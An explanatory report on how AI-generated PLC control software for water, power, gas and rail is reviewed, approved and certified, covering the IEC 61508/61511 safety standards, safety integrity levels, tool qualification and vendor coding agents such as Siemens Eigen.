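# Human approval and certification of AI-generated control software in safety-critical infrastructure

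## Control software, the AI tools that write it, and where people approve it

Control software reads sensors and commands equipment in a plant or network. It starts the pumps at a waterworks, switches circuits in a substation, holds the pressure in a gas main and sets the signals on a railway. For decades engineers wrote it by hand, or with generators that followed fixed rules. Language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, now write it too, and the makers of industrial controllers sell tools for this. The usual safeguard is approval, in which a named person decides that the program may go into operation. Some equipment also needs certification, a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or system meets a standard.

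### What the controller does

Most control software runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats one short routine for as long as the plant runs. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the controller and the devices connected to it as a control loop. A sensor takes a measurement, the controller compares it with a target and calculates a command, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor carries out the command.

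Take a water tank with one pump that fills it and one sensor that reports the level as a percentage. The specification, the statement of what the software must do, has three parts. The pump starts below 30 percent, it stops above 80, and it stops in any case when a float switch near the rim trips. In Structured Text, one of the standard PLC languages, the program could look like this:

```
IF Level < 30.0 THEN
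    PumpRun := TRUE;
ELSIF Level > 80.0 THEN
    PumpRun := FALSE;
END_IF;

IF FloatSwitchHigh THEN
    PumpRun := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

The PLC first copies the state of every input into memory. It then runs the program from top to bottom on that copy, writes the results to the outputs, and starts again, typically within milliseconds. At a water level of 25 percent, the first condition holds and the pump runs. Between 30 and 80 percent, neither condition holds, so `PumpRun` keeps its last value and the tank continues to fill. Above 80 percent, the pump stops, and it stays off until the level falls below 30 percent again. With a single threshold, the pump would switch on and off repeatedly around that level and wear out.

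Some of the program's behaviour comes from the cycle and is easy to miss when reading the code. The outputs change only at the end of a pass, so only the last assignment to each output takes effect. Here the float switch lines come last and override everything above them. If someone moved those three lines to the top, the program would still compile, fill the tank, stop at 80 percent, and pass every test in which the level sensor works. But if the sensor stuck at 25 percent, the float switch lines would set the pump to off, the next lines would set it back to on within the same pass, and the tank would overflow.

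### Ordinary control and safety functions

Even with the program's instructions in the right order, the float switch relies on the same controller as the code it has to overrule. If the PLC freezes with the pump output on, or if someone loads a bad program, the protection is lost. That may be tolerable for a drinking-water tank but not for a petrol tank, where engineers build a safety function, which brings equipment to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises. The high-level trip then has its own sensor, logic and means of cutting power to the pump, whatever the ordinary controller commands. Engineers grade such functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, according to how reliably they must work.

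Safety instrumented systems were historically stand-alone, with no connection to the rest of the control equipment, according to NIST. Many are still independent. Some newer designs let the safety and control systems communicate, or combine them in one device, but the safety part must still meet the same international standard, IEC 61511.

Siemens, the German industrial group, sells controllers that hold a standard program and a fail-safe program side by side (*Programming Guideline for S7-1200/1500*, 2018). Engineers write both in the same environment, TIA Portal, but need an additional software package for the fail-safe one. Siemens' *Programming Guideline Safety for SIMATIC S7-1200/1500* (2023) gives an example of how the two share a processor. The fail-safe program takes 5 milliseconds to run and the standard program takes 30, and the fail-safe program has higher priority, so it interrupts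 the standard one. Running the fail-safe program every 10 milliseconds takes half the processor's time, while running it every 30 leaves more time for the standard program but makes the safety functions respond more slowly.

In such a controller, priorities, passwords and a different programming package keep the safety program separate. Previously, it ran on a separate controller with no wired connection to the first. An AI tool that connects to the engineering environment therefore works in the same project as the safety program.

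Power, water, gas and rail depend on both kinds of software. In a substation, ordinary control software switches circuits according to demand, while a protective relay can act on its local program without waiting for the control centre. On a gas line, one program regulates the pressure and another shuts a valve if the pressure gets too high. In one of NIST's examples, a rail control system stops a train before it enters a section of track that is flooded or occupied by another train. Failures also spread from one network to another. NIST describes a scenario in which the grid's control system loses a communications link, a large generating unit goes offline, and the resulting blackout affects water treatment and pipelines.

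### Where people approve a change

NIST notes that engineers improve or extend existing systems far more often than they design new ones, so people usually approve changes to existing systems. Suppose the water company adds a second pump to the tank. Companies name the stages differently and often merge them for small jobs, but the usual sequence is roughly as follows.

| Stage | What the approver has to go on | What the approver decides |
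|---|---|---|
| Specification | A text: the second pump starts below 20 percent; both stop above 80, or when the float switch trips | Whether this is what the plant needs |
| Design | Signal list, wiring, program blocks, the division between ordinary control and safety functions | Whether the design covers the specification |
| Code | The program, a colleague's review, perhaps a simulation | Whether the code may go to test |
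| Factory test | The program on a controller at the supplier's works, with simulated sensors | Whether it behaves as specified and may leave for the site |
| Site test | The program with the real pumps, pipes and instruments | Whether the plant works as intended |
| Loading for operation | The tested version and a slot in the plant's schedule | Whether this version may run in this controller from now on |

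The last two stages overlap in practice. The program has to be in the controller before anyone can test it with the real pump, so a plant may give one permission to load it for the test and another to leave it running.

Most of these approvals concern verification, which means checking that the software meets its specification. Validation, which means checking that the finished system does what the plant needs, happens mainly at the site test. Verification can easily miss an error in the specification itself. For example, if the specification sets a tank's upper limit at 80 percent but the overflow pipe sits at 75 percent, the code can pass its review and the factory test, and the tank will still overflow before it reaches the limit.

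Siemens advises engineers to specify each module of a safety program in advance, based on the risk assessment, and to keep modules simple enough for a colleague to review or simulate without running the machine. Once a module has passed acceptance, engineers can reuse it in later projects without repeating the acceptance, and they can lock it against changes with a password. The controller's change history shows which user altered or downloaded the safety program, but Siemens warns against using this log to detect changes to the program. The log records users' actions, so someone still has to check what the program now contains.

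Errors found after control software is installed are slow and expensive to fix. According to NIST, both the vendor and the plant's owner need to test an update thoroughly, and the owner may have to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead and revalidate the system afterwards. A waterworks may have to wait for its next outage to make a correction that an office software team could often ship the same afternoon, so more depends on the person who approves the program before it is installed.

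### The tools on sale in 2026

Siemens's Eigen Engineering Agent became generally available on April 20, 2026, according to the Canadian trade publication Motion and Mechatronics. Siemens had piloted it with more than 100 companies in 19 countries. Eigen is a language-model agent that connects to TIA Portal and can look up a project's existing program blocks, data structures and devices. When an engineer gives it a task in plain language, Eigen breaks the task into steps, carries them out, checks the result against the project's requirements and repeats the work until the result is, in Siemens's words, "ready for review".

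Siemens' product page for the *Eigen Engineering Agent* lists code generation in SCL, the company's version of Structured Text, and in ladder logic, a graphical language that resembles a relay wiring diagram. Eigen also writes test logic, fixes compile errors, checks code against a style guide and explains old, undocumented programs. The automation blog Antomatix describes users of its predecessor, the Engineering Copilot, pasting generated code into the project, then compiling and downloading it after their own review. Pasting was tedious, but it meant that a person handled every block. Eigen can put the code straight into the project.

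Siemens' *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* (2026) describes how the company expanded what the agent can do in June 2026. From a description of a machine's stations, devices and behaviour, Eigen now generates a complete project within minutes, including the division into modules and the data structure. This used to take a team days. Eigen also reads electrical design files and creates the matching PLC data. Where it detects inconsistencies it "resolves or flags them", according to Siemens. An engineer can decide what to do about a mismatch that the agent flags, but may see only the result if the agent resolves it. An approver relies on the design, the code and the tests, among other things, and one tool can now produce much of all three.

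Siemens claims that Eigen completes work two to five times faster than manual methods, with up to 80 percent higher "solution quality" and 50 percent greater engineering efficiency. In its announcements, Siemens does not define solution quality or explain how it was measured. It also says little about infrastructure, and none of the customers it names is a utility. CASMT builds production lines for electric vehicles, ANDRITZ Metals supplies metal-processing plants, and Prism Systems is a US automation firm.

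Schneider Electric, the French maker of electrical and automation equipment, offers a PLC Code Generation Copilot in its EcoStruxure Automation Expert platform that generates, explains and tests PLC code. The company argues that general-purpose models produce boilerplate that ignores the hardware, and it constrains its own tool with validated code libraries, coding rules, hardware limits and knowledge of the customer's applications. Human experts review the generated logic and feed their corrections back into the repository. Schneider Electric says the tool cuts development time by up to 30 to 50 percent, but doesn't specify whether that figure includes review time. As part of its case for the tool, it estimates that in many machine-building firms as much as 80 percent of an application stays the same from one project to the next. This repetition makes review easier if the reviewer can trust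 the reused code and the tool hasn't changed it.

Both vendors assign the final check to people. Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* describes engineers as "reviewing output, rather than building from scratch". Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, a blog post about a trial of the tool, reports Siemens as stating that nobody can guarantee the complete syntactic and semantic correctness of the generated code and that engineers must check it. For that trial, the blogger planted a fault in a conveyor program, writing `Run := Start AND Stop` where the motor needed `Run := Start AND NOT Stop`. Both lines compile, so a reviewer has to know what the stop signal means to see which is wrong. Neither vendor describes a mechanism that blocks unreviewed code from reaching a controller, so whether anyone reads the code depends on the customer's procedure.

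Neither Siemens nor Schneider Electric says plainly in its product descriptions whether its AI tool may write safety functions. Siemens promises that Eigen meets industrial standards for "correctness, safety, and reliability", but this does not address fail-safe programs, and its list of features omits them. Schneider Electric also refers to safety standards without saying whether its copilot may write a safety function. Programming languages once formed a partial barrier between Siemens's AI tools and safety programs. The November 2022 manual for Siemens's safety package lists ladder logic and function block diagrams, another graphical language, as required knowledge, but not SCL, the language on which the older Copilot concentrated. Eigen writes ladder logic, and newer releases also handle function block diagrams, according to Antomatix. The language therefore no longer keeps the tool out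 of safety programs, although the separate package and its access protection may. A customer who wants to keep generated code out of the safety program should put that rule in writing rather than assume that the product enforces it.

### Writing the code and running the plant

A language model that writes the tank program finishes its work before the pump starts. The PLC then runs ordinary code, with the same lines on every pass, and an engineer can read, simulate and test that code beforehand. AI can also run inside the control loop and influence the equipment while it operates. In that case, people are approving a model whose outputs depend on data it has not yet received, and they can learn much less about its behavior from reading the code.

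Official guidance has concentrated on AI in operation. In December 2025, nine cybersecurity and law-enforcement agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published voluntary advice titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies note that some modern PLCs already run small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help to maintain a safe state. They describe language models as being used mostly in business networks, well away from the controllers. Coding tools fit this division poorly because the model may run in a vendor's cloud, but the code it writes ends up in the PLC.

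The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments, because models can produce plausible but false answers. Their concern is mainly false information that reaches operators. It is debatable whether the warning also covers a model that sets the trip level for a high-level shutdown months before start-up. Setting that level is still a safety decision, and the code applies it every time the water rises.

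For AI that only makes recommendations, CISA and its partners suggest putting its output through the plant's existing change management process, which would also handle generated code. They ask for more caution when AI influences control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI actively updates the control logic of a running plant, they want safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to trigger human intervention. In that last case, writing code is no longer separate from running the plant, because each update is a new program and the plant doesn't stop for a factory test.

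When a model writes code in advance, there is time for every approval in the table. But the engineer receives a program that compiles, has passed tests from the same tool, and has tidy comments and a consistent style, which used to be signs that a competent person had thought about the tank. A signature on such a program could mean that someone found the faults the automatic checks missed, or only that the company has someone to hold responsible if the tank overflows. It is therefore unclear what the engineer's approval adds to the earlier checks.

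## How safety-critical software is certified

The meaning of a signature on control software depends on the rules under which it is given. For safety functions, most of those rules come from one standard, IEC 61508. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the current edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, in 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT appeared. It covers a safety function from the first hazard study until the equipment is scrapped. Several industries have adapted the standard, and refineries, chemical works and other process plants use a version called IEC 61511.

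### From a hazard to a target

Under IEC 61508, analysts assess the plant before they consider its software. They list the hazards, estimate how often each could cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and compare the result with the risk the company can tolerate. Where the risk is too high, they divide the necessary reduction among several measures, such as a relief valve, a wall around the tank or a safety function. The safety function's safety integrity level (SIL) depends on how much of the reduction it must provide. The standard does not prescribe the SIL for a given hazard or a single method for determining it.

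In a hypothetical example, the ordinary level control on a petrol tank fails once in ten years in a way that would overfill the tank, and the company tolerates one overflow in 5,000 years. The tank's high-level trip may then fail on no more than one demand in 500. That is a probability of 0.002, which falls in the band for SIL 2.

| SIL | Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand | Average dangerous failures per hour |
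|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The probability of failure on demand applies to functions that rarely have to act, roughly once a year or less, like the trip. The hourly failure rate applies to functions that act more often or all the time, such as supervising a train's speed. IEC allows no claim below 10⁻⁵ on demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system, because it considers these the best that fairly complex equipment can currently achieve.

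Engineers then calculate whether the equipment meets the target. For a single device, a common approximation is λ × T / 2, where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until someone tests the device, and T is the time between tests. Suppose the company tests the trip every year, or every 8,760 hours. With failure rates of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for the level sensor, 1 × 10⁻⁸ for the controller and 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the contactor that cuts the pump's power, the results are 0.0009, 0.00004 and 0.0004. They add up to about 0.0014, which is below the 0.002 limit for this tank. If the company tested only every two years, the sum would double to about 0.0027, which is still in the SIL 2 band but above the tank's limit.

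### Why software has no failure rate

The figures in that sum describe parts that break at random as they age, but programs don't age. Suppose the programmer sets the trip to act at a reading of 900, meaning millimetres, but the sensor reports a percentage. The trip will fail on every demand, and the calculation will still give 0.0014. The IEC calls this a systematic failure. The cause is in the design, so every copy has the fault from the first day, and a second controller running the same program would fail at the same moment.

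According to IEC, the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard's committees instead drew on industrial experience and judgement to set requirements for avoiding and controlling the faults that cause these failures. A company that meets all the requirements may claim that the function achieves its target. A supplier that describes a program as suitable for SIL 2 therefore means that its developers used methods IEC considers adequate for that level. Nobody has measured whether the program fails only once in several hundred demands, and testing for the lower failure rates required at higher levels would take impractically long.

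The convention rests on evidence that planning, review and testing led to good software in projects where a programmer had worked through the logic line by line. If a language model writes the trip program, the company can still produce a plan, a review record and a test report, but the 2010 edition gives no basis for deciding whether the same steps justify the same claim for generated code.

### The software lifecycle and its tables

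Part 3 of the standard covers any software that forms part of a safety-related system and any software used to develop one, including coding tools (IEC, 2010). The development phases appear in much the same order in the draft of a new edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025). Writing the code is one of about a dozen steps. The team first specifies the software's safety requirements and plans the validation. It then designs the architecture, chooses tools and a programming language, designs the modules in detail and writes the code. Next it tests the modules individually, the modules together, and the software on its real hardware, and finally validates the result against the safety requirements. Engineers often draw the sequence as a V, with each level of testing opposite the document it checks.

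*CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) is a checklist for assessors from The 61508 Association, a British industry group. For the software requirements specification, an assessor checks that it has a revision number, that someone has reviewed and approved it, and that its authors are the people named in the project plan. The assessor also checks that each requirement in a sample is precise, unambiguous and derived from the requirements for the whole system. If a model drafts the specification, a named person still has to be listed as its author.

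The same checklist requires the company to keep its source code, tests, reviews and development tools under version control and to be able to rebuild any earlier version. Keeping only the prompt is not enough, because a language model may return a different program from the same prompt.

Each phase also has tables of techniques, graded by SIL. For the specification, The 61508 Association lists semi-formal methods, computer-aided specification tools and tracing between system and software requirements as "highly recommended" at SIL 3. At SIL 4 it adds formal methods, which express the requirements mathematically. A company may leave out a highly recommended technique if it records its reasons, as Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended* explains for the equivalent hardware tables. The assessor then decides whether the reasons are good enough.

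An annex to Part 3 adds an informal scale of rigour. The lowest grade has few or no objective criteria for acceptance. Its examples are field trials and black-box tests, in which the tester chooses inputs by judgement and checks only the outputs. The middle grade has objective criteria, such as how much of the code the tests exercise, and the highest uses systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. The suggested minimum is the lowest grade for SIL 1 and 2, and the middle grade "where available" for SIL 3. A SIL 2 trip can therefore satisfy the guidance with tests that an experienced engineer considers sufficient. How well those tests work for generated code depends on whether the engineer can guess where a model is likely to go wrong.

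### What the certificate covers

Independent certification bodies, rather than IEC itself, certify products, usually for device manufacturers. For a safety controller, the body examines the hardware, the built-in software and the manual. The 61508 Association's checklist covers this built-in software, in products such as PLCs and intelligent sensors, but not application programs that engineers develop under IEC 61511. At SIL 3, the association also calls for another body, such as the British accreditation service UKAS, to oversee the certifier.

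A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from the level sensor through the controller to the contactor, so the term "SIL 3 controller", often used in catalogues for a certified device, is shorthand. For single components, the 2010 edition introduced a separate grade called systematic capability, which expresses how confident people can be that design faults won't undermine a function of a given SIL. In a draft of Part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), IEC clarifies that a company can apply the standard to part of a safety function, but that doing so does not give that part a final SIL.

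For the petrol tank, the certificate means that the controller will very probably execute the trip program as written, but it doesn't cover whether 900 was the right number to use in that program.

### Assessment and change under IEC 61511

The companies involved normally verify and assess the program for a particular plant under IEC 61511, rather than obtaining a certificate for it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces the text of the standard's first edition (2003), which India adopted as a national standard. IEC replaced that edition in 2016 but kept its central element, the functional safety assessment.

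The assessment is an investigation, based on evidence, of whether the safety system achieves the safety it should. The assessment team needs technical, application and operating expertise, and at least one senior competent member from outside the design team. The 2003 text suggests assessments at five stages:

1. after the hazard analysis and the safety requirements
2. after the design
3. after installation and validation
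4. after some experience of operation
5. after a modification, and before decommissioning

That edition requires only the assessment after installation, which the team must complete before the hazard is present, in this case before any petrol enters the tank. The team confirms, among other things, that analysts have studied the hazards, the system matches its safety requirements, validation is complete and operators are trained. Nothing on the list requires the assessors to read the program. Ed Marszal, president of the US safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of the committees behind the standard, treats the assessment as an audit with spot checks. The assessors therefore rely heavily on whoever reviewed the code before them.

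That earlier review may not be thorough. Marszal explains on the company's podcast that in firms that build control systems, the engineer who writes the safety program has very likely written its specification too, and may have wired the cabinet. The committee is simplifying the software clauses because the current ones assume separate teams, which seldom exist. It also chose the word "design" deliberately, because some members wanted a reviewed design document and others would accept an idea in the engineer's head. An unwritten design works less well for generated code, because a reviewer can compare the program only with the safety requirements and the prompt, and the prompt was written by the engineer whose understanding the review should test.

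IEC 61511 requires a procedure for initiating, documenting, reviewing, implementing and approving every change made after start-up, except a like-for-like replacement. Replacing a broken valve with an identical one is like for like. A program block regenerated by a model is hard to fit into that exception, even if the engineer asked for the same behaviour, because the new code may behave differently in cases the request did not mention. The 2003 edition also requires functional safety assessment of development tools, with the degree of assessment depending on the tools' effect on safety.

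### Restricted and general languages

The standard that applies to a program depends partly on the language it is written in. A fixed language only lets the user set parameters, such as the range of a pressure sensor. Limited-variability languages, such as ladder logic and function block diagrams, let engineers combine predefined functions. IEC 61511 covers application programs written in both kinds of language. Programs written in a general or "full variability" language, such as C, must follow Part 3 of IEC 61508, which is more demanding.

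Safety controllers narrow the choice further. According to Control Design's *Which IEC 61131-3 languages are best for programmable safety controllers?*, they typically allow operations such as AND, OR and NOT, along with basic timers and counters, but not floating-point arithmetic or certain other timers. Some accept Structured Text, but often only for simple operations. Marszal adds that most engineers just connect blocks from the vendor's library, such as one that trips when two of three sensors agree.

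These limits help with generated code because they rule out many errors that are possible in C and keep programs short enough to read. They do little against wrong logic. A safety controller would accept the line with the missing `NOT` in Antomatix's conveyor program, for example, because it uses only permitted operations. Marszal had not yet tried a language model on a safety PLC when he recorded the podcast, but he considers it inevitable that models will write ladder logic and function blocks.

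### How independent the assessor must be

IEC 61508 requires the assessor to be more independent of the developer as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises, from an independent person to an independent department to an independent organisation. An independent person takes no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that do the work. An independent organisation has separate management and resources, though a large company may have one in-house.

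The 61508 Association lists the minimum independence for an assessor as an independent person at SIL 1 and an independent organisation at SIL 4. At SIL 2 the minimum is either an independent person or an independent department, and at SIL 3 it is either an independent department or an independent organisation. The stricter option suits projects with a complex or novel design, new technology, or a team with little experience of similar designs. A company's first safety program written by a language model would at least count as new technology, so an assessor could reasonably insist on the stricter option.

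An engineer who prompts a model and then reads the resulting code is not independent, even though the model wrote it, because the engineer is still responsible for it. The tables specify how independent the assessor must be from the developer, but they do not limit how much code one person may assess in a day, a gap that matters more as code becomes easier to produce.

### What each signature attests

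By the time petrol flows into the tank, several people have signed for the trip, and a later change adds another signature.

| Who signs | What the signature attests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certification body | The controller's hardware and built-in software meet IEC 61508 up to a stated level | The program that this plant loads |
| Code reviewer | The program meets its specification, as far as the review and tests went | Whether the specification is right |
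| Engineer in charge of validation | The installed trip meets its safety requirements | Situations that the requirements and tests omit |
| Functional safety assessor | The evidence supports the claim that the trip is safe enough | Faults outside the material the assessor sampled |
| Approver of a later change | Someone has reviewed the change and its effects | Effects that the review missed |

Only the code reviewer has to look at the program's logic in detail. If that reviewer skims a generated program, validation may catch the mistake with 900, because a test can raise the level to the trip point, but it may miss one that appears only when a sensor fails during a restart.

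### Rail, nuclear power and aviation

CENELEC's *EN 61508-1:2001* (2001) records that the European rail standards EN 50126 and EN 50128 grew out of early drafts of IEC 61508. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and kept the grading of software by SIL. Nuclear power has its own version of IEC 61508, called IEC 61513. Under it, IEC 60880 covers software for the functions most important to safety, and IEC 62138 covers software for less critical ones.

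Aviation developed its rules separately. DO-178C applies to software in aircraft, and DO-278A applies to ground systems such as air traffic control. DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a failure could cause a catastrophic accident, to E. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how developers at level A trace every system requirement through two layers of software requirements to the source code and its tests, and trace every piece of code back again. Code that traces to no requirement counts against the developer even if it works. This rule would be useful for AI-generated code in other industries, because a model may add a timeout or a default value that nobody requested.

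| Field | Who examines the software | Main evidence | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants (IEC 61511) | Assessment team with a senior member from outside the design team | Safety requirements, verification and validation records, change records | Usually the company that runs the plant, under national rules |
| Rail (EN 50716) | Verifier and validator in the project, then an independent assessor | Plans, specifications and test reports for each phase, graded by SIL | Rail authority, for the vehicle or installation |
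| Nuclear (IEC 60880, IEC 62138) | Independent verifiers, then the regulator's specialists | Records of each phase, strictest for the most important functions | National nuclear regulator, through the plant's licence |
| Aircraft (DO-178C) | Independent reviewers at the developer, then the authority or its delegates | Tracing, reviews, analyses, tests and process records | US Federal Aviation Administration or European Union Aviation Safety Agency |
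| Air traffic systems (DO-278A) | Independent reviewers at the developer, then the service provider or authority | Much the same as for aircraft | Aviation authority, or the service provider under its supervision |

Process plants, unlike the other sectors, normally don't need an outside authority to accept the software before it runs. The operating company can approve the program itself, and it also bears the cost of any delay.

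According to Zietsman, aviation specialists have concluded that DO-178C does not work for neural networks in flight, because a network's requirements and behaviour are linked only statistically. Generated code does not have this problem, because reviewers can trace it like any other program. DO-178C mostly requires more of the same work for generated code as for other programs.

### Software outside these rules

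Most of these requirements apply only to safety functions. IEC 61508 excludes a system that can reduce the risk to a tolerable level by itself and needs less than SIL 1 to do so. IEC 61511 defines the ordinary control system as one that performs no safety function with a claimed SIL. The program that fills the petrol tank, as opposed to the trip that stops an overflow, therefore needs no functional safety assessor, graded techniques or independent department. The drinking-water tank in the earlier example has no separate safety function, so its whole program falls outside these requirements. Much of the software that regulates pressure, schedules pumps and switches circuits in response to demand also falls outside them.

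IEC 61511 lists five industries as examples: chemicals, refining, oil and gas production, pulp and paper, and non-nuclear power generation. The list omits water supply and electricity networks, but it is open-ended, and a utility can choose to apply the standard.

The SIL calculation depends on how often the ordinary program fails, even though the argument for this boundary is that the safety function protects people whatever the ordinary program does. In the example, the ordinary program fails once in ten years. For control equipment that does not follow the standard, IEC 61511 allows analysts to assume a rate only slightly lower, at best 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in eleven years. With a failure every ten years and a trip that fails on 0.0014 of demands, the tank overflows once in about 7,000 years. If generated code in the ordinary program raised its failures to one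 a year, the tank would overflow once in about 700 years, seven times as often as the company tolerates. This could happen without any change to the safety program, its certificate or its assessment.

A company can guard against this by counting how often the trip has to act. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 requires procedures for comparing actual demand rates with those assumed in the risk assessment. That check works only after the code is running, and it may take years to reveal rare failures. Until then, protection depends on whatever review the company chooses for its ordinary control software.

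### The revisions under way

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was still in force in early December 2026, but the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists the next edition as expected in early 2027. *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (Ladkin, 2022) reported that national committees had received a first full draft for comment, and predicted that parts of it would make some people "very unhappy". A draft for voting followed in February 2025. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on June 1, 2026. Voting on it closed on November 13, but IEC (2026) still listed the document as in development.

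According to IEC, the new Part 1 has more detailed requirements on people's competence and new ones on independence. The 2025 draft sets separate minimum levels of independence for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. In Part 3, IEC has added requirements for regression testing, the repeating of earlier tests after a change to check whether it broke anything. Regression testing will be especially relevant where a tool can rewrite a whole module in response to a small request.

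The 2025 draft of Part 1 also extends the standard to some AI. It sorts AI algorithms into three classes and applies to class I, which engineers can develop and check by existing safety methods. It covers class II only with extra requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. These classes concern algorithms that run in the safety system. A language model that only writes the program is closer to a compiler or a test tool, and Part 3 gains a new annex on how much confidence people may place in such tools.

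IEC 61511 is further behind. The collection that IEC (2026) began selling in February as "IEC 61511:2026" still contains the 2016 edition of the main standard with its 2017 amendment. Marszal expects the next edition to merge or drop some of the software requirements so that one engineer can take a safety program from specification to finished code, and he sees AI coding tools as another reason for that change. The simpler rules would match how small firms already work. But they would also require fewer checks by a second person, at a time when the engineer who signs for the program may no longer be the one who wrote it.

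## Trusting the code generator or checking its output

Engineers used programs to write control code long before language models existed, and the safety standards have rules for such generators. In a process called tool qualification, a company can gather evidence that the generator works correctly and then skip some checks on its output. With a qualified generator, the approving engineer mainly has to read the input. Alternatively, the company can treat the generator as untrusted and have people or tools verify all the code it produces.

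### How the standards grade tools

IEC 61508 sorts development tools into three classes, according to what a fault in the tool could do to the finished program.

| Class | Effect of a fault in the tool | Examples | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Cannot reach the running program | Text editor, version control | None specific to the tool |
| T2 | May hide an error in the program, but cannot create one | Test tool, or an analyser that examines code without running it | Documented behaviour, and an assessment of how the tool could fail |
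| T3 | May put an error into the program | Compiler, code generator | As for T2, plus evidence that the tool works as documented |

A tool's class depends on how a team uses it. A language model that writes the trip program for the petrol tank is a T3 tool, while one that only writes tests for that program is T2. If the model drafts the specification in prose, the standard's examples suggest T1, because the T1 examples include requirements tools that generate no code. That seems too lenient, since a wrong trip level in the draft would end up in the program.

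For a T3 tool, the evidence can be a record of successful use in similar projects, validation tests, or both. In the tests, the company runs the tool on many inputs, compares the results with the documented behaviour, and records the version, the settings and every discrepancy. A new version needs its own justification. Without such evidence, the company may still use the tool if it has effective measures against the faults the tool could introduce. A company that wants to use a language model in a safety project would probably have to rely on this last provision.

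In aviation, DO-330, the companion to DO-178C for tools, defines a finer scale of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), with TQL-1 the strictest. The required level depends on the tool's role and on how critical the aircraft software is.

| Software level | Tool that produces part of the software | Checking tool whose results also justify dropping other checks | Checking tool that replaces only its own check |
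|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

DO-178C requires a tool to be qualified only when a team uses it to skip, reduce or automate a required check without verifying the tool's output. A team that carries out all the checks may use any generator. The table also shows why leaving a generator untrusted can be worthwhile. At level A, a trusted generator needs TQL-1, which means developing it with roughly the same rigour as the flight software, but a tool that checks the generator's output needs only TQL-4 or TQL-5.

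### A qualified generator: SCADE

SCADE Suite, from the engineering-software company Ansys, includes a code generator qualified at TQL-1. The German testing body TÜV SÜD has also certified it for IEC 61508 up to SIL 3. Engineers draw diagrams or write equations in a language called Scade, and the generator turns them into C. In textual form, the program for the water tank is a single equation:

```
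PumpRun = if FloatSwitchHigh then false
          else if Level < 30.0 then true
          else if Level > 80.0 then false
          else (false -> pre PumpRun);
```

`pre PumpRun` is the value of `PumpRun` in the previous cycle, and `false ->` supplies a value for the first cycle, when there is no previous one. If the engineer omits that starting value, the tool rejects the program. Each output has exactly one equation, so, unlike in the Structured Text version, a later line cannot override an earlier one.

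The generator translates each construct by a fixed rule. The resulting C code allocates all its memory in advance and contains no recursion, and a reviewer can trace each part back to the model. If the generator were not qualified, a level A team would have to review and test the C code against the model. With a qualified generator, the team can skip much of this work and spend the time on the model. It still has to test the compiled program on the real hardware, because the C compiler is a separate tool with its own faults.

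Qualifying the code generator doesn't ensure that the model is correct. If the engineer puts the float switch condition third instead of first, a level sensor stuck at 25 percent will keep the pump running, and SCADE will reproduce that mistake in the C code.

### An unqualified generator: CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has built a generator for safety programs and checks its output instead of certifying the tool. Germinario, Fernández and Blanco, in *Towards Automatic Generation of Fail-Safe PLC Code Compliant with Functional Safety Standards* (2023), describe how it turns a cause-and-effect matrix into ladder logic for Siemens controllers. The rows of the matrix are causes, usually sensor signals, and the columns are effects, usually actuators or alarms. A matrix for the petrol tank could look like this:

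| Cause | Cut the pump's power |
|---|---|
| Level high | X |
| Sensor healthy | N |
| Leak detected | TON(5) |
| Outlet valve closed | A1 |
| Pipe pressure high | A1 |

An X means that the cause triggers the effect when it is active, and an N means that it does so when inactive. TON(5) requires the cause to last more than five seconds. Causes marked A1 must all be active together. Any one of these conditions is enough, so the column as a whole means:

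```
CutPower = LevelHigh
           OR NOT SensorHealthy
           OR (LeakDetected for more than 5 s)
           OR (ValveClosed AND PressureHigh)
```

In ladder logic, this becomes four parallel branches that lead to one output. The parts of the column match the branches one to one, so a reviewer can check them off side by side. The method suits logic in which the outputs depend only on the present inputs, apart from short timers. It doesn't suit the ordinary pump program, because when the level is between 30 and 80 percent, the program has to remember whether it was filling.

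The tool's first large test was a safety system for a bench where CERN tests superconducting magnets. The specification had 19 matrices and more than 350 variables, and the tool produced one program block per matrix. Engineers had spent an enormous amount of time writing the existing program by hand, and CERN planned to load the generated one in a later upgrade.

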